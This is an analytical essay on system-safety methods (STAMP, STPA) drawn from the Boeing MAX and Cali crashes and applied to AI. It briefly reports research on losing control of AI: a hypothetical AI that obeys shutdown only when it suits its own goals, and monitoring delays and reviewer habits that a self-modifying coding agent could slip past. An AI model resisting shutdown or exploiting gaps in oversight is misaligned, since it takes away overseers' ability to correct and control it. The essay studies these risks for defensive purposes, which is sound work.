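Boeing briefed the FAA's flight test staff on the higher limit for MCAS. But KNKT thinks the FAA's flight control specialists may never have heard about the change, because Boeing did not update the safety assessment for the stabiliser. The FAA also accepted Boeing's proposal to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing argued that MCAS worked automatically, that pilots would not encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered any malfunction.

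Dobbe rests his reading of the crashes on these five findings. They are good evidence that management and oversight contributed, but they don't establish how much. The committee set out to investigate Boeing and the FAA, so its findings leave out the repair shop's test instrument and the missing entries in Lion Air's log. Commercial pressure and delegated checks are normal in the industry, so they can't by themselves explain why this airplane crashed when others did not.

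KNKT named a wider range of causes. At a press conference, its investigators listed nine contributing factors and said the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been absent, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance as issues*. A comparison of the two crashes suggests that the nine factors were not equally important. MCAS's dependence on one sensor contributed to both crashes, whereas a proper sensor test in Denpasar or a fuller log entry would probably have saved only flight 610.

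### Did the component work?

The MAX crashes seem to show that a component can meet its specification and still help to kill people. When MCAS received a high angle-of-attack reading, it pushed the nose down, as Boeing had programmed it to. Some people who work on AI alignment go further and call MCAS an aligned system, using a common definition in which an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what its designers want. They argue that MCAS acted to keep the airplane out of a stall, as Boeing's designers wanted, but killed 346 people because its information was false. They conclude that an aligned AI could also be deadly.

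This reading explains why checking whether MCAS responded correctly to its input would not have revealed the problem. It also identifies a gap in the idea of alignment, since a system with good aims can still have false beliefs.

But it overstates how well MCAS met its specification. The House committee found that MCAS violated Boeing's own design guidelines, which prohibited any "objectionable interaction" with the pilots' flying and required that MCAS should not hinder them in pulling out of a dive. MCAS therefore met the part of its specification covering when and how far to move the stabiliser, but failed the part covering its effect on the piloting. Other components did not work either. The sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, and the alert that Boeing had described to the FAA was missing from most of the fleet.

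The word "aligned" is a bigger problem. MCAS was a fixed rule and had no goals. If following its program made it aligned, then every working thermostat is aligned too. Defenders of the example correctly reply that Boeing could have built MCAS with a neural network. But a capable AI system with good aims might have compared the two sensors and noticed that one reading was implausible. MCAS could not do this because Boeing had not given it the second reading. It lacked competence, which is also a property of the component. The example supports the conclusion that alignment isn't enough for safety, but it doesn't show that the missing part lies outside the AI model.

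Designers could have planned for this event, because the 25 earlier stall warnings had shown that these sensors occasionally fail. KNKT says that Boeing should have foreseen it.

That supports the opposite reading, that MCAS was simply a badly designed component. KNKT wrote that it "was not a fail-safe design and did not include redundancy". Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed US Airways 1549 on the Hudson, told Congress that manufacturers should first design aircraft without "inadvertent traps" for pilots. This reading identifies what the two crashes had in common and suggests an obvious remedy. An engineer who holds it might reasonably add that Boeing only needed to compare the data from the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors and could have done so without a new theory of accidents.

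Calling the design bad doesn't explain why experienced engineers built MCAS this way, or why nobody stopped them. Boeing knew how to use two sensors, but the system's hazard rating didn't require it to. The judgement that the design was bad also depends on facts outside the component. One sensor would be fine for a system that switched on a cabin light. It was dangerous in MCAS because MCAS could move the stabiliser so far, and because pilots didn't respond as Boeing expected. The flaw was in the component, but an engineer needed to know about the rest of the airplane, including its crew, to see how serious it was.

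Boeing had reason to know that moving MCAS to a different aircraft could affect its safety. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), the company argued to regulators that the system's success on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence for the MAX. But the system on the MAX had key differences, so Boeing had changed the component as well as its surroundings. This makes the case an imperfect illustration of Leveson's point that the same part can be safe in one place and dangerous in another.

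Kroll and colleagues accept the general principle that safe components do not make a safe system, but they illustrate it with Chernobyl and list the MAX under incentives. That seems the better place for it, because the MAX is a poor example of good components combining to cause a disaster. It shows how commercial pressure and weak checks can let a dangerous component into service, which is a reason to care about institutions.

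### What changed before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. The airplane stayed on the ground in the United States until November 2020, although some people had expected a quick software fix.

Boeing rewrote the software so that MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates once when the angle rises, instead of repeatedly, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. The comparison alone would probably have saved both flights, since only the left sensor gave false readings on each. Boeing also had to make the alert for disagreeing sensors work on every MAX.

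Pilots now also learn about MCAS and have to train in a simulator before they fly the MAX, an expense Boeing had wanted to spare its customers. Good Morning America reported that regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London in September 2020 to review Boeing's proposals.

It is uncertain how much training could have achieved without new software. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin telling them to use the runaway stabiliser procedure if a bad sensor caused unwanted nose-down trim. The old software stayed in service, and flight 302 crashed anyway. This suggests that the written procedure was not enough, but training might still have worked, since a bulletin is much less than a simulator session.

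Reforms to oversight mostly affect the next design, so they could do little about the MCAS already in service. KNKT asked the FAA to work with other regulators to review what designers assume about pilots. The House committee wanted the FAA to develop "a more aggressive certification and oversight structure", as quoted in AVweb's *House Committee Faults Boeing, FAA For MAX Crashes*. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do checks on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

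Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the original MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee took this as evidence against the regulations, since an airplane that satisfied them had crashed twice in five months. It also reported that further safety problems had emerged while the MAX was grounded, and comparing two sensors would not have fixed those.

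## How system safety explains accidents and looks for hazards

Every investigator works with some idea of why accidents happen, which safety engineers call an accident model. The model affects which facts the investigator collects and which repairs they recommend. Leveson developed STAMP because she thought older models left out too much. The crash of American Airlines flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, shows how STAMP differs from three rivals: the chain of events, the Swiss cheese model and the theory of normal accidents.

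### One letter in a flight computer

On the night of 20 December 1995, a Boeing 757 from Miami was descending towards Cali with 163 people on board. Gerdsmeier, Ladkin and Loer (1997) reconstruct what happened from the official report. The crew had expected to fly past the airport and turn back to land, but they accepted the controller's offer of a straight-in approach from the north. This left them less time, so they descended quickly with the wing spoilers raised as speedbrakes.

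The new route used a radio beacon called Rozo. On the pilots' chart its identifier was R, so the captain typed R into the flight management computer, which can steer the aircraft along a chosen route. But in the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. He would have had to type all four letters to select Rozo.

The aircraft turned left, away from its route, and the crew did not notice for 90 seconds. They then turned to fly parallel to the original route, but they were among mountains and still descending. When the ground proximity warning sounded, they tried to climb but left the speedbrakes extended. The aircraft hit a ridge, and 159 people died. It would have cleared the top if it had been 200 feet higher, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crew's Confusion Is Cited in Colombian Plane Crash*.

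The engines were working, and the FAA's *Boeing 757-223* notes that the ground proximity warning was too. The 757 had flown for 13 years without a fatal accident.

### The chain of events

In the simplest model, an accident is the end of a chain of events. Each event leads directly to the next, and breaking any link prevents the accident. Investigators work backwards from the accident until they reach an event they are willing to call the root cause.

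Describing an accident as a chain of events helps identify repairs. The last events in the chain at Cali were the terrain warning, the attempted climb and the pilots' failure to retract the speedbrakes. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require new types of airliner to retract the speedbrakes automatically when pilots try to escape from terrain, and that it study the same change for existing aircraft.

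But a chain doesn't explain why one event led to another. Leveson takes two events that nobody disputes, the pilot's request for the Rozo approach and his typing of R, and shows that at least seven explanations could connect them:

- The pilot changed course in a hurry without checking the effect on the flight path.
- The captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot.
- The chart and the computer used different identifiers for Rozo.
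- The computer gave no sign that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest.
- American Airlines had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers in South America.
- Jeppesen, which supplied both the charts and the navigation data, had not told airlines how the two differed.
- No worldwide standard covered companies that supply such databases.

All seven are compatible with the facts, so the "root cause" depends on where the investigator stops. Leveson repeats Jens Rasmussen's suggestion that investigators often stop at the operator because it is hard to trace causes back through a human being. Aeronautica Civil, the Colombian aviation authority, did much the same in its *Cali Accident Report*. Its four probable causes are all failings of the crew, who planned the approach badly, did not abandon it, lost track of where they were, and kept relying on the computer when it confused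 them. The report lists the mismatch in names only as a contributing factor.

People can die when the search for an accident's causes stops too early. In 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The floor partly collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the pilot landed safely. According to Leveson, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked for a way to stop handlers forcing it. Investigators had recommended changing the aircraft's design. Two years later the same thing happened to a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

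Gerdsmeier and two colleagues point out that all four official causes of the Cali crash would still have been true if the aircraft had cleared the ridge and landed. Those causes therefore can't fully explain why it crashed. The researchers instead drew a branching diagram that included a cause only if the accident would not have happened without it. The diagram contains more than 50 events and conditions, including the Colombian government's decision to give both beacons the same identifier and frequency.

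Their diagram weakens Leveson's case against event-based models, because it traced causes as far as governments and industry standards without a new theory of accidents. But it did not help them decide which causes were important, and they knew of no accepted logical method for doing that.

### Swiss cheese

James Reason, a British psychologist, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, such as a check by a second pilot, and each hole is a weakness in it. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people at the controls. Others, which Reason called latent conditions, come from decisions that designers or managers made long before the accident, and they may do no harm for years.

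At Cali, the second pilot should have checked the captain's entry, and both pilots should have noticed the turn. The controller might have noticed it too, but he had no radar. The last defence, the ground proximity warning, sounded too late for the crew's climb to clear the mountain. The duplicate identifier was a latent condition. On this view, it is more useful to ask why one wrong letter got past four defences than why a tired or hurried man typed it.

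The Swiss cheese picture is less helpful for explaining why holes line up. Several of the holes at Cali had a common cause. The crew were short of time after accepting the new runway, and their haste contributed to the missed check, the unnoticed turn and the use of the speedbrakes. Reason knew that holes open, close and move, so this is more a limit of the picture than of his thinking.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats the slices in the Swiss cheese model as essentially equivalent to a chain of events. That seems a little unfair, because a hole in a slice can represent an identifier that had been ambiguous all along, which has no obvious place in a chain that starts with the new runway.

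### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system with two properties will eventually have an accident, however careful its staff are. The first is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor understand at the time. The second is tight coupling, where one event follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

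Cali fits Perrow's description of complexity well. The naming rule for charts, the different naming rule for databases and the autopilot each worked as intended, but together they turned the aircraft towards Bogotá. Perrow's theory also makes it easier to sympathise with the crew, who had to work this out at night during a descent.

The pilots were partly responsible for the coupling, however, because they could have declined the new runway or stopped descending while they worked out where they were. The theory also gives little help in choosing a repair, and it is hard to test. This type of aircraft had flown for 13 years without a fatal accident, and it is unclear whether 20 years would have counted against the theory.

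*Beyond Normal Accidents* concedes that engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, but argues that they can still prevent whole classes of accident by removing the hazard behind them. For example, they might replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or give two plugs different shapes so that nobody can connect the wrong wires.

The response to the Cali crash supports them. According to the FAA, the crash prompted the requirement for terrain awareness systems on airliners. These compare the aircraft's position with a stored map and can warn of a mountain ahead, whereas the older equipment mainly measured the height above the ground directly below. The new systems work whether the crew is lost because of a duplicate identifier or for a reason nobody has anticipated.

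### STAMP: accidents as a failure of control

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) starts from the *safety constraint*, a limit on behaviour that must hold to avoid a hazard. For flight 965, the relevant constraint was that an aircraft must stay well above the ground until it reaches the runway. In Leveson's theory, an accident happens because the people and devices responsible for a constraint did not enforce it adequately.

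A constraint can be enforced in many ways. Leveson gives the example of a high-power electrical outlet behind a door. If the circuit runs through the door, opening the door cuts the power, and little can go wrong. A designer could instead use a sensor and a computer, but then the sensor has to detect the open door, the computer has to interpret the signal, and a switch has to cut the power before anyone touches the outlet. Leveson calls the simple arrangement a passive control and the computerised one an active control. Procedures, inspections, laws, insurance and even self-interest also count as controls.

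The *control structure* is the arrangement of people, organisations and devices that enforce the constraints. In a regulated industry, legislators are at the top, followed by regulators, company management, and then operators and machines. Laws, standards, budgets and instructions go down, and reports and measurements come up. Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, with communication between them. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, has to tell airlines what it assumed about how they would fly the aircraft, and the airlines have to tell the manufacturer how the aircraft performs.

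Control can fail at each level in four ways. The level may never have set the constraint, it may give inadequate instructions, the level below may not carry them out, or the feedback may be missing or misunderstood. At Cali, apparently nobody was responsible for making sure that R meant the same beacon on the chart and in the computer.

The *process model* is what a controller, human or automatic, believes about the state of the thing it controls. A thermostat's process model might contain only the current temperature and the target. A pilot's includes the aircraft's position and height, and what the computer is about to do. Leveson takes from control theory four conditions that every controller has to meet, and the crew of flight 965 met only some of them:

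- *A goal.* The crew wanted to land soon without hitting a mountain.
- *A means of action.* They could steer and climb, although the speedbrakes weakened the climb.
- *A model.* They believed that R stood for Rozo, so they were wrong about where the aircraft was going.
- *A means of observation.* It was dark, with few lights on the ground, and the computer had removed the waypoints along the route from the display.

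A STAMP investigator would therefore concentrate on how the crew came to misunderstand their situation and why they did not correct the mistake sooner. Aeronautica Civil would reply that the crew had "numerous cues" to give up the approach. Both views can be true, because the cues were there but the equipment made them harder to notice.

STAMP also allows for change over time. Rasmussen argued that people under pressure to save time and money gradually move towards the edge of what is safe, and that each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. The movement isn't random, because people are looking for efficiency, so Leveson thinks managers can predict it and watch for signs of it. She calls it migration towards higher risk, and it is often known as drift. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* illustrates drift better than Cali, where most of what went wrong happened in a few minutes. The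 ferry capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. A few years earlier, a sister ship had made a crossing with its doors open and arrived safely.

STAMP has two weaknesses. It does not rank the causes of an accident, and it provides no way to estimate how much each change would achieve. Leveson deliberately avoids ranking causes because she thinks arguments about which mattered most turn into arguments about blame. She prefers to put effort into whatever is easiest to change and will prevent the most accidents, but identifying those changes requires the estimates that STAMP cannot provide.

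The other weakness of STAMP is that almost any accident fits it. If an aircraft crashes, by definition nobody enforced the constraint against crashing. Leveson and Thomas describe STAMP as a set of assumptions about how accidents occur, and it is probably best to judge it by whether it leads people to useful discoveries.

### Using STPA on a hospital assistant

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the method for applying STAMP before anything has gone wrong. The handbook divides it into four steps. Suppose that a hospital wants to use an AI assistant that reads a patient's record and drafts medication orders, which a clinician then approves, edits or rejects. (The example is invented.)

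The analysts begin with the losses that the hospital wants to prevent:

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers an injury.
- L-2: Private medical information leaks.

They then list the hazards, described as states of the whole system:

- H-1: A patient receives a drug or dose that conflicts with their current condition, allergies or other medicines. [L-1]
- H-2: A patient does not receive a drug they need in time. [L-1]
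- H-3: People without permission can read a patient's record. [L-2]

The list leaves out "the model invents a dose" because that is a possible cause of H-1, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazards are meant to define what unsafe means. The analysts then state the opposite of each hazard as a safety constraint, such as "patients must receive the drugs they need in time". They should also add constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if a patient gets the wrong dose, staff must detect it and treat the effects.

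Next comes a diagram of the control structure, which for this hospital might include:

- a medication committee, which decides what the assistant may draft and receives incident reports
- the developer, which updates the assistant and receives error reports
- the clinician, who approves, edits or rejects drafts and sees the record and test results
- the assistant, which reads the record and drafts orders
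- pharmacists and nurses, who prepare and give the drugs and report how the patient responds

In the third step, the analysts go through each control action and work out when it could lead to a hazard. There are four kinds of *unsafe control action*. For the clinician's authorisation of a drug, they might look like this:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the action | The clinician does not authorise an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis | H-2 |
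| Taking the action | The clinician authorises penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it | H-1 |
| Taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The clinician authorises a blood thinner before the surgeon has stopped the bleeding | H-1 |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | The clinician leaves a potassium drip running after the patient's level has returned to normal | H-1 |

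Each entry includes the circumstances, because authorising penicillin is usually fine. The analysts must keep an entry even if a pharmacist would probably catch the mistake, because STPA covers the worst case, in which the pharmacist might be too busy to notice.

The last step is to write scenarios that explain how an unsafe action could come about. In the following one, the assistant's answer is right for the record it read:

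1. At 6 a.m. a blood test shows that a patient's kidneys are working normally, and the result goes into the record.
2. At 10 a.m. another test shows that the kidneys are failing. The laboratory sends results to the record in batches, and the next batch is due at noon.
3. At 11 a.m. the assistant reads the record and drafts the standard dose of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys.
4. The clinician compares the draft with the record, finds that they agree, and approves it.
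5. The nurse starts the drug.

If the drug runs continuously, its level in the blood eventually settles at the dose rate divided by the volume of blood the kidneys clear of it per hour. If the nurse gives 60 milligrams an hour, healthy kidneys that clear 6 litres an hour would keep the level at 10 milligrams per litre. If the kidneys clear only 2.4 litres an hour, the level rises to 25 milligrams per litre, two and a half times the level assumed in the assistant's draft.

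The laboratory's test was accurate, and its computer sent results on schedule. The clinician checked the assistant's draft, but against the same out-of-date record the assistant had used, so the check was not independent. A test of the model would probably miss the problem. If evaluators gave the model stored records and compared its drafts with experts' answers, they would mark this draft correct.

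The hospital could send urgent results immediately, show the age of each result beside the draft, or block approval while a kidney test is pending. The developer could also improve the assistant itself by training it to point out old results and ask for new ones. In either case, someone had to look at the laboratory's schedule to discover what to improve.

Other scenarios start with a safe decision that nobody carries out. The clinician might cancel the order at noon, after the pharmacy has sent the drug to the ward. The analysts can also look for drift. If clinicians spent 40 seconds on each draft in January and 8 seconds in June, the hospital would have reason to worry even if no patient had been hurt.

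### What researchers found when they tried it on AI

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They did the interviews between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The researchers explained STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and asked for first impressions. In FMEA, engineers list the ways each part or step can fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

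Most of the interviewees liked the structure of both methods. They appreciated that STPA begins with the people who could be harmed, and that it covers how a model fits into a larger decision. But one product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a new type of person. Others did not know where to draw the boundary of a system, or how to analyse a language model with no particular use. Several wanted evidence that STPA worked before they tried it. Nobody in the study had to carry out a full analysis, so it is evidence of the method's appeal more than of its results.

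Two years later, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) reported three full analyses in *From Silos to Systems*. One covered a Dutch system that uses linear regression to predict sepsis in premature babies. Another covered a Canadian project to set insulin doses by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The third covered image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author did the analyses, using information from developers and published papers. For the image generators, she also interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15. She drew three control diagrams for each case, covering data collection, model development and use.

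The researchers concluded that the steps of STPA could be applied to AI with few changes. The losses ranged more widely than in aviation, from a baby's death to an artist's loss of creativity. All three cases included a scenario in which feedback between teams was missing, for example when developers used data that another group had collected for its own purposes.

The sepsis case resembles the hospital example. A doctor who does not understand why the alarm went off might order the wrong test. The researchers also noticed that the control structure depends on hospital policy. The alarm only informs doctors if they may ignore it, but it controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The medication assistant would likewise control clinicians if they had to justify every draft they rejected.

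These cases show that researchers can apply STPA to quite different AI systems. They don't show that it works better than other methods, because the researchers did not try another method on the same systems. The people who adapted the method judged the results themselves, although they checked their findings with experts and had four people try out their guidelines.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) examine how humans could lose control of advanced AI. They chose STAMP partly because it already treats accidents as losses of control. But STAMP uses the phrase much more broadly. A wrong dose in the hospital would count, whereas AI researchers usually mean that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system.

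Barrett and colleagues studied a simple loop in which humans control a process that contains an AI. They made a table of how properties of AI could cause trouble in the controller, its process model, the controlled process, the sensors and the actuators, which analysts can use as a set of prompts. For example, an AI might work faster than its human controllers can follow, or obey a shutdown command only when doing so does not interfere with its own goals. The paper does not cover groups of AI agents, AI that improves itself, or the regulators above the human controllers. It also doesn't compare STPA with other methods, and the researchers say that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. A separate question is whether the approach works at all for an AI that can act on its controllers.

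*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of these studies. It uses three methods to analyse an imaginary AI company that lets a coding agent change its own software. The company is based on public documents from real developers.

The first, STECA, is a method related to STPA for checking early plans. It found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published safety arrangements. The documents named someone who could expand the use of an AI model before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it, though the company may well have such a person in practice. The documents also named nobody responsible for incident reports or for assessments of catastrophic risk, although the law requires some developers to produce such risk assessments.

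Using STPA, the researchers found ways a correct decision could come too late. The safety team might decide to shut down the agent only after it had done damage, because the warning was waiting in a queue or the company's procedure took too long. The public documents described monitoring with a delay of about 30 minutes, during which a coding agent can do a lot.

The researchers used the third method, FRAM, to look for harm that ordinary variation can cause even when no control has failed. In one pattern, staff gradually add exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, while the amount of code grows and the number of reviewers does not. In another, the agent explains its code to the reviewer, who then checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The clinician who checked the draft against the same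 old record did something similar.

These problems are plausible, and testing the model alone would not reveal them. But Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real company and did not confirm that any of the problems occur. They also lacked the data to rank the problems. A developer would have to check whether each one applies to its own arrangements.

### Does STPA find more, and does it make anything safer?

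Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons of their own method, STPA, with older techniques, analysts using STPA found every scenario that the others found and many more, often involving software or accidents in which no part failed. They add that STPA took much less time and money. In some of the comparisons, they report, the system had already had an accident that nobody had told the analysts about, and only those using STPA found its cause.

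That last kind of test is the most convincing, because the analysts could not work backwards from the answer. But the claims come from the people who developed the method, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at the developers' own workshops for details. Independent comparisons with published results would be stronger evidence.

A longer list of scenarios is also not necessarily better. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios, of which 10 describe serious problems, and an STPA team lists 200, of which 12 do. The STPA team has found two additional serious problems, which could matter a great deal. But the engineers now have 160 more scenarios to read, and they may lose patience before they reach those two.

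The people interviewed in 2022 expected STPA to be expensive, while its inventors call it cheap. The two groups were probably comparing it with different alternatives. An aircraft manufacturer has to do some kind of hazard analysis anyway, so STPA might save it money. Many AI companies would otherwise do no formal hazard analysis, so almost any method would add to their costs.

The results also depend on who does the work. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts could draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards. They used a language model to suggest scenarios and warn that this could have skewed the list. John Thomas, who wrote the handbook with Leveson, has tried to make the last step more systematic. His aims in the slides *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) include helping beginners who get stuck and giving reviewers a way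 to find gaps. Other methods have the same difficulty. When Gerdsmeier and colleagues ran a simple computer check on their diagram of the Cali crash, it found inconsistencies that all three of them had missed.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether STPA reduces accidents. The handbook's case for STPA is based on what analysts find, and none of the four AI studies measured whether fewer people were harmed or whether harm was less severe. Leveson acknowledges that airliners owe much of their safety to older methods, so their record can't show whether STPA prevents accidents.

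Such evidence would be hard to get even in aviation. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and has one accident per million flights. Over ten years it would expect five accidents. If STPA halved the rate, it would expect two or three, but the number could easily fall from five to three by chance. Researchers could combine data from many airlines, but those that adopt a new safety method may also be more careful in other ways. Evidence would be easier to get in a hospital, because medication errors are much more common than plane crashes. The hospital could use STPA to choose changes, introduce them on some wards before others, and count the wrong doses on each.

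## What counts as the system, and whether a model can be safe by itself

The hospital's analysts found the problem of the late kidney result only because they had treated the laboratory as part of the system. So the claim that people can judge safety only for a whole system depends on what counts as part of the system, and writers on AI disagree widely about that.

### Matching an airplane's parts to AI

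Most parts of the airplane example have a rough counterpart in AI:

| Airplane | Nearest match in AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | The trained model | An engine supplies thrust, but a model may also make decisions |
| Airframe and flight software | The application around the model, with its interface, filters and links to other software | Developers can rebuild an application in days |
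| Pilot | The person using the application | Most users have no training, and some AI agents work with nobody watching |
| Airline | The organisation that puts the application to use, such as a hospital | Many people use AI on their own |
| Air traffic control | AI companies' monitoring for misuse | Each company watches only its own service |
| Regulator | The authorities that enforce AI laws | In most countries a developer can release a model without anyone's approval |

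The model is the hardest part to place in the airplane analogy. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, explain that in older designs the model was the part of a program that predicted events, such as food decaying in a closed fridge. A different part chose what to do. A large language model working as an agent does both, so it is something like an engine that also flies the plane.

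Developers also train some of the rules of use into the model, such as refusing to help with weapons. An airline, by contrast, keeps its rules in a manual that inspectors can read and managers can change. Kroll and colleagues warn that a large model seems to be a single component but actually combines many components, inputs and human decisions.

The other big difference is that a model can have many uses at once. An engine is on one aircraft at a time, and its manufacturer knows roughly what kind of aircraft that will be. The same model can draft drug orders for a hospital, mark essays and write code for a bank. If it misplaces a decimal point once in 100,000 answers (an invented figure), this hardly matters in a quiz app, but in the hospital one draft in 100,000 has a dose ten times too high or too low. If an update raises the rate to one in 1,000, every application that uses the model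 gets worse on the same day, including those whose owners changed nothing.

### Where to draw the boundary

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses one of the narrowest definitions of an AI system. It covers the trained model, any further training for particular tasks, and possibly filters on inputs and outputs. The system is ready to go into a product but does not include the product, so the screen on which a clinician approves a draft would be outside it.

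The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 also counted the user interface as part of an AI system. A week later Dobbe objected that this definition still left out the user and covered only the technical part of the system. He worries that analysts who stop at the interface will look for remedies there, and may not think of training the staff, changing a protocol or banning a particular use.

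*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps the technical definition of a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. But it defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, rather than as avoiding harmful outputs, as the 2025 edition did. The new definition is closer to Dobbe's view, since whether an output harms anyone depends on what people do with it. Dobbe informally reviewed the 2026 edition, and Shalaleh Rismani, who had applied STPA to three AI systems with him, was one of its core writers.

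The new edition also gives some reason to doubt that a narrow definition leads people to overlook remedies. It has sections on institutional challenges and on making society more resilient, both of which go well beyond the interface. Weidinger and her colleagues also looked beyond it, despite their even narrower definition.

Kroll and colleagues draw the widest boundary. Their "AI system" includes data pipelines, user interfaces, procurement, incentives, cultural beliefs, and political and economic forces. Nobody could analyse all of that, and they ask analysts to include only as much of a system's development, operation and management as they need to trace how it could lead to the losses they have defined. If the loss is a patient's injury from a wrong dose, the laboratory's schedule belongs in the analysis, but the politics of health funding belongs there only if someone can show how it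 leads to wrong doses.

Sun and colleagues found that policymakers have focused more on systems than on models. In more than 80 policy and standards documents and 37 academic studies, they counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models. Many of the system definitions cover only machines and software, however, so this doesn't show that policymakers had Dobbe's kind of system in mind.

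For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus other components, including an interface. They want regulators to be able to tell who has which duties, because the EU's AI Act gives different obligations to companies that provide models and those that provide or use systems. A safety analyst may reasonably need to draw the system's boundary in a different place than a lawyer would.

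### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and her colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid much of this dispute by asking what evaluators should study. They propose three layers, each of which adds context, and use misinformation as an example:

- *Capability:* How often does the AI system produce false statements?
- *Human interaction:* Do the people who read those statements believe them? This may depend on who they are and whether the application labels its output clearly.
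- *Systemic impact:* Does widespread use damage public knowledge or trust in the media? This may depend on whether institutions such as fact-checkers can correct the errors.

The researchers describe the first layer as critical but insufficient. A model that often makes factual errors might do little harm to readers who check its claims, while a more accurate model might mislead readers who have stopped checking.

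They also collected other people's published safety evaluations of generative AI. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report that 85.6 per cent covered the capability layer, 9.1 per cent human interaction and 5.3 per cent systemic impact. This is good evidence of an imbalance in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT was released. But these figures count evaluations and don't measure the money or effort spent on them. One researcher can write a set of test questions in a few weeks, while a study of how AI affects trust in the news might take a large team several years.

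The figures also predate some kinds of evaluation that don't fit neatly into the layers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes tests of the monitoring meant to catch its models misbehaving inside the company. These tests examine a safeguard around the model but involve no ordinary users.

### The argument that no model is safe by itself

The three layers are compatible with calling a model safe or unsafe, as long as evaluators then look further. Some writers go beyond this and argue that the label makes no sense for a model. Their reasoning has roughly this form:

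1. Whether a model causes harm depends on the context in which people use it.
2. A general-purpose model has no fixed context.
3. So it means nothing to call such a model safe.

*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, which the software engineer Jeffrey Snover wrote shortly after attending a workshop on STAMP at MIT, argues that a model is not safe or unsafe by itself. Snover compares a model to a hard disk. A disk that holds a hospital's only copy of its patient records makes the records system unsafe, but the same disk could be one of many in a safe system, so he thinks it is nonsense to ask whether the disk itself is safe. Likewise, a model in an app that recognises hot dogs does no harm when it mistakes a bratwurst for one, but the same model could be dangerous if it recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor.

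Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, for two reasons. The first is that people can set safety goals only for a particular use, and they derive the model's requirements from those goals. The second is what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software lacks the physical limits of a material like steel, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands the whole. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case, because even its developers know little about how the models work inside.

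These arguments aren't entirely consistent. If calling a general-purpose model safe is meaningless, calling it unsafe should be too. Yet when Dobbe asks whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe, he answers "In some ways, yes." Snover is more consistent, since he denies that a model's flaws make it unsafe. But Dobbe's practical advice doesn't depend on treating a safe general-purpose model as an oxymoron. He suggests using simpler models, or something other than AI, for many safety-critical tasks, and someone could accept that advice just because complicated software is hard to check.

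### Does harm depend on context?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, defend this premise with the example of phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and include a link for an employee to open. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which was not in the model's input. To be sure that a model never writes phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it writing emails at all. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

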